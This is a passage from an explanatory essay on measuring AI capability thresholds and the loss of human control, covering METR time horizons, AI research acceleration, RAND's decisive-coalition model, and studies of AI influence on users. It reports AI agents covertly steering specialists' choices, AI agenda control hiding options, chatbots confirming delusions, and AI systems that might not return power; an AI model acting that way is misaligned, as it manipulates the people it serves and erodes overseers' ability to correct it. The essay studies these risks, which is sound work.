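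Counting tasks, roles and decisions would have revealed nothing here, because no employer had given the models this work. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and told the public on 1 December, less than three weeks later, whereas in most of the earlier cases the public waited years.

### Did the ability appear suddenly?

Within one generation, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on Zero Energy to succeeding in every completed run. Researchers had been arguing about such jumps since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of its examples, small models got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply once models passed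 a certain size.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic answer, for example, counted as correct only if every digit was right. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

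The effect appears in a 50-step job where any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, the chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If a job has 50 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% to 95% of the time would nearly always fail a test that scored only finished jobs. Raising its per-step success rate from 95% to 99% would raise its score from 8% to 61%.

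The same calculation fits The Last Ones closely enough to be useful. The first Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which implies a reliability of about 96.3% per step. The newer Mythos did so in six of ten, which implies 98.4%, so a gain of about two points per step doubled the success rate. At 96.3%, a model that stopped at its first failure would complete 18 steps on average. The first Mythos averaged 22, so the steps were not equally hard.

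Irregular's graded results suggest that the jump on Zero Energy also looks sharper than the underlying change. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on Irregular's easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. These gains are large, but far smaller than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

The jump can still be harmful. An attacker who completes 22 of 32 steps hasn't taken over the network, so all-or-nothing scoring matches the damage better than partial credit does. Schaeffer and colleagues' point is most useful for prediction. An evaluator who tracks each step can see that a model is approaching the point where small gains matter most, even while the count of complete successes stays near zero. Demirer and colleagues' chains of office work also had a point where small gains mattered most.

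No existing scale settles how large a jump in capability is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that tests can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a one-point gain may mean different things at different places on the scale. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the challenges Irregular labelled "hard" than on those it labelled "easy". A threshold avoids part of this problem because it depends only on whether a model can do a particular thing.

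### METR's time horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, which rises more steadily. Models attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

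A model can have a long time horizon and still be unreliable. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, but it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of 71 minutes or less. An employer who relied on the 12-hour figure to leave the model unsupervised on a day and a half of work would find that it failed half the time.

The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. METR's original data showed a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little more than threefold a year.

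METR's own researchers have described many weaknesses in the measure. METR (2026) examined them in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours:

- The roughly 230 tasks included none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks could change a result by a factor of two in either direction.
- Leaving out the tasks that were publicly available cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.
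- Errors in the estimates of human working time might inflate the best models' horizons by a large amount, though the researcher could not say how much.
- Changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes reduced its horizon from 12 hours to nine.

In the last result, the better performance produced a worse score because it had fewer careless failures on short tasks. Even a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the estimate for long tasks.

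Human times for the longest tasks were also mostly guesses. By January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the resulting 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. A 24-hour threshold would have been useless for that model, because the data could not show whether the model had crossed it.

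The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

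A more basic objection is that ordinary work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the forecast horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison uses extrapolations instead of METR's direct measurements, and some of the real requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete. But those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

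METR's November update also included work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is therefore weakest as a guide to the work that matters most for human control, such as deciding what to do and judging whether the result is good.

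### How much warning is left

A threshold needs a safety margin because protections take time to build. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off when a model's horizon reaches a quarter of the dangerous level, which leaves two doublings. The developer has 14 months to prepare if the horizon doubles every seven months, but just over seven months if it doubles every 3.6. If better security takes nine months to install, an alarm that would have given enough warning on the old seven-month trend now goes off too late.

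Experts have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The AI Security Institute also underestimated progress on cyber tasks, for which it has its own time horizon measure. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute cut its estimated doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then beat that projection.

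Progress in one area may also bring a dangerous ability in another. The institute thinks cyberattack skills are increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company could therefore approach a cyber threshold without trying to, so it needs to test even models it trained for something else.

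### When the dangerous ability is AI research

Thresholds for AI research link capability to the displacement of human researchers. From 2024, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. This defines a capability by a human role, but it doesn't measure displacement, because Anthropic could keep all its researchers after a model reached the threshold, or stop hiring junior researchers before any model did.

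Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use a more demanding definition. They set the threshold for a "superhuman AI researcher" at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could replace its staff with the best people in the world. In November 2026 all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. If they are right, the self-improvement that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared would start in a workplace that had already handed most of its tasks to AI.

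They moved their forecast forward because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

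A controlled experiment can measure part of this speed-up more directly. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task with an easily measured result, so it provides little evidence about choosing which research to do.

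Research speed also doesn't show whether people or AI make the decisions. Suppose two laboratories each run 1,000 experiments a month, twice as many as a year ago. People choose all the experiments in one laboratory, while AI chooses 900 of them in the other. Both would cross a threshold for doubled research speed, but only the second has handed AI most of the decisions about what its next model will be like.

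A developer could set thresholds for that handover too. It could record what share of experiments people choose, and plant faults in the agents' work, as the benefits office did. It might commit to revoking the agents' permission to change its safety monitoring without approval if reviewers caught fewer than 16 of 20 planted faults two months in a row. Like the capability thresholds, this would specify an action before anyone had a reason to argue about it, but the trigger would be a loss of oversight rather than a gain in ability.

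Outsiders would still need to know when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know METR's estimate of the speed-up but can't check most of the reasons for it.

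## RAND's model: measuring who can decide an outcome

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND mathematician Alvin Moon and policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux try to measure directly whether people can overrule an AI when they disagree with it. A laboratory that only counted the experiments people chose would know how much deciding they still did, but not whether they had this power. Moon and Boudreaux describe an institution by listing the groups that could settle a choice if their members agreed.

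### Decisive coalitions

The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is any group of members. It is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any four members are decisive but not minimal, since three would be enough. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions.

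Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and whether those members are people or AI systems. The table shows the last measure for a committee that replaces its members with AI one at a time.

| AI seats | Share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
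| 1 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A count of roles would treat the second and third replacements alike, because each removes one person and raises AI's share of the seats by 20 points. But after the second, the three remaining people can still decide alone if they agree, while after the third only the AI systems can. A count of tasks would also miss this change, because the members' work stays the same. Replacing people gradually can therefore shift power suddenly, although the column of all-human coalitions gives some warning by dropping from ten to four with the first AI seat.

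AI can have a lot of influence before the third replacement if its systems vote together, as copies of one model might. With two AI seats, the people can outvote the pair only when all three agree. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, they will split three times out of four, and the pair will then decide the outcome. The pair will be on the winning side in seven votes out of eight, and each person in five out of eight.

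### How people can lose power without losing a vote

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human power. In "human disenfranchisement", fewer people take part in decisions. If two members of the original committee retire and nobody replaces them, a decision needs only two people instead of three. Every coalition is still all-human, so the change is visible only in the size of the minimal coalitions. In "AI enfranchisement", AI systems gain a say, as in the table, which changes the composition of the coalitions but not their size.

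In "agenda control", AI has no vote but influences which options people get to consider. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know about the options AI had excluded.

An old voting paradox shows how powerful agenda control can be. Suppose five people must choose one project to fund, and they rank the projects as follows.

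| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Clinic | Library | Road |
| Two | Library | Road | Clinic |
| One | Road | Clinic | Library |

The clinic beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats the road by four to one, and the road beats the clinic by three to two. An AI that shortlists two projects for the final vote can therefore make any of the three win. It has less power when one project would beat both of the others, because it can then change the result only by keeping that project off the shortlist.

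People cast every vote in this example, and all ten minimal coalitions consist only of people. The metrics would show the AI's power only if someone calculated them for all three projects, including the one that never reached the committee.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The composition of the coalitions is a better guide to human power than the distance from this end state. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, but the jurors haven't lost control to a machine. The committee with five AI members has ten minimal coalitions, so it hasn't reached the end state even though people have no votes left.

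### Power outside the rules

In a much earlier RAND paper on a similar problem, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) analysed the power that rules give to members of a group and warned that this alone could not predict how they would behave. Cigna's denials illustrate this limit, because each medical director who signed them was formally a decisive coalition of one person, so the metrics would have shown complete human control.

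People outside the formal coalition can also settle an outcome. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose job in 1983 was to notify his leaders of incoming missiles. When the warning system reported five American missiles, he called it a false alarm instead of following procedure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A list of the people who could order a nuclear strike would have left Petrov out, even though he controlled which warnings reached them, and the list would not have changed if software had taken over his job.

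Influence of this kind is hard to observe even when researchers create it themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to examine data with an AI agent and recommend whether to extend or end a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options and, without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour.

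The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This is the rate we would expect if the agent decided 72% of the choices and had no effect on the rest, half of which matched its preference by chance. The agent's four random preferences were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Yet only 15% of the specialists mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

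Planting errors, as in the benefits office, would not have exposed this influence, because neither option was wrong. The experiment was small, but an agency could use the same method wherever two options are equally lawful and reasonable. It could randomly vary which one its AI recommends and see how often the final decision changes.

### Whose vote is it?

An AI that follows someone's instructions may not count as a separate voter. Suppose AI systems hold three of the committee's five seats. If each follows the instructions of a different absent member, those members have kept their votes. If all three follow the chair, the chair can decide everything alone, so power has moved from several people to one. If all three run on the same company's model and nobody has told them how to vote, the company's training choices may determine the outcome.

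In each case, the table shows no all-human coalitions and one all-AI coalition. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to record who can change each system's vote. Even if the systems obeyed perfectly, Kulveit and colleagues would still worry that the institutions instructing them will stop serving the public.

### An AI on a real board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as an independent director with voting rights and said it analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The board had seven members in April 2025, according to KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a stock exchange notice. The fund's *Board of Directors* now lists seven people and SKAI, with Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov as chairman.

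Assume that all members vote, that their votes count equally and that a proposal needs a majority of the whole board.

| | Seven people | Seven people and SKAI |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 4 | 5 |
| Minimal coalitions | 35 | 56 |
| All-human minimal coalitions | 35 | 21 |
| All-AI minimal coalitions | 0 | 0 |

Under these rules, SKAI's vote matters only when exactly four of the seven people support a proposal. It can then block a proposal that would have passed before it joined, but it can never pass one that most of the people oppose.

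A small change to the rules, allowing the prime minister to break ties as chairman, would give a different answer. SKAI would then matter only when he was on the losing side of a four–three split among the people. By siding with him, it would create a tie that he could break in his own favour. The AI seat would therefore give him more power over the other directors, which a simple comparison of human and AI seats would not show.

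Counting roles would show no loss, since the board still has seven people, and counting decisions would show a mostly human board making all of them. The fund announced the change, so nobody had to discover it. The state, as the fund's sole shareholder, elects the board, so it could presumably remove SKAI. But if SKAI also began to select which proposals the directors saw, its influence could grow much larger without any change to the board's membership or voting rules.

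### The records a government would need

To apply the model to its own departments, a government would need to record, for each important type of decision:

- the approval rule that staff follow in practice, including who can veto or reverse the result
- who can change the instructions of each AI system involved
- the options that existed before any AI narrowed them down
- what the AI recommended, what people chose and how long they took

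Boudreaux suggests similar warning signs, including how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. He cares most about the trend, because thousands of acts of delegation can leave nobody really deciding, even if each one is sensible. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

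Most governments already have rules and membership lists for their committees. The options an AI left out are harder to recover, because it may never write them down. A national total would also require a political judgement about how to weight committees, since one that chooses office furniture shouldn't count as much as one that sets benefit rules.

### Giving up judgement in private conversations

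RAND's metrics are about groups. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner is still the only person who can decide, so a list of coalitions would not show any loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* looks for such a loss in this kind of conversation. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used Claude to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

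The researchers considered people disempowered if their beliefs became less accurate, their value judgements stopped being their own, or their actions no longer matched their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary gives the rates for severe cases.

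| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands Claude many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first rate alone would produce about 76,000 of them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

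The researchers also found signs that some of the harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 5,600, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some of them wrote, "It wasn't me." More often, in about one conversation in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and most of those users showed no regret. Both rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

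Users generally asked Claude what to do and accepted the answer without being pushed, and they rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users and found that a sense of gaining agency influenced how they used AI. That sense can be accurate. Boudreaux says his agency has grown because he can now build apps, but he worries that he will accept whatever a model offers, so he writes down his ideas before asking it. Still, the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that satisfaction is a poor test of whether someone is still using their own judgement.

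The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The researchers saw single conversations with one company's product, so they couldn't follow a person over months. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in Claude, in its users or in who left ratings.

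### Minimum human participation

For areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its wording. Suppose a five-member committee needs four votes to act, and the law requires at least one person in every decisive coalition. The committee could then have three AI members. Its two human members could together block any proposal, but they couldn't pass one without AI support, even to remove the AI members.

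If the law instead required at least one decisive coalition made up entirely of people, the committee could have at most one AI member. The four people could then remove the AI if they all agreed. A veto lets people stop a bad decision, but to take back control they also need the power to make decisions.

Any minimum could become a formality if the people only signed what AI recommended, as courts and legislators have found with insurance denials. Competition would also make a minimum hard to keep, especially in the military, where a slower decision could lose a battle. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might insist on human control of their rivals' weapons as well as their own, because fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than an enemy's officers. Compliance would be difficult to check. Inspectors enforcing a nuclear treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile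 from a permitted one that looked identical, but no comparable measurement exists for software.

### Could people take over again?

Boudreaux gives three reasons a loss of control might be irreversible. The AI systems in charge might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions could be too costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge this would require.

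The benefits office could run such a test by switching off its AI for a day. Before automation, each officer settled ten claims a day. If the office has since shrunk to 20 officers, they can settle at most 200 of the day's 1,000 claims without AI. If hiring and training 80 replacements took 125 working days, the backlog would reach 100,000 claims. An office that had kept all 100 officers could in principle settle every claim, but if lack of practice had slowed each of them to seven a day, it would fall 300 short. The test should also check the officers' accuracy, since they could keep up by approving everything.

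Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers to design agents that support critical judgement, and employers to adopt routines that keep overseers using their skills. A regular day without AI could give staff practice and also serve as a measurement for the office.

Skills can also disappear from a whole society. In a theoretical model by Acemoglu et al. (2026), people who get very accurate answers from AI put less effort into learning, and so add less to shared knowledge. If that knowledge falls below a critical level, it can collapse. Better ways of pooling knowledge make a collapse less likely. The benefits office might not notice such a decline for years, because officers who learned the work before AI arrived could keep passing the test until they retired.
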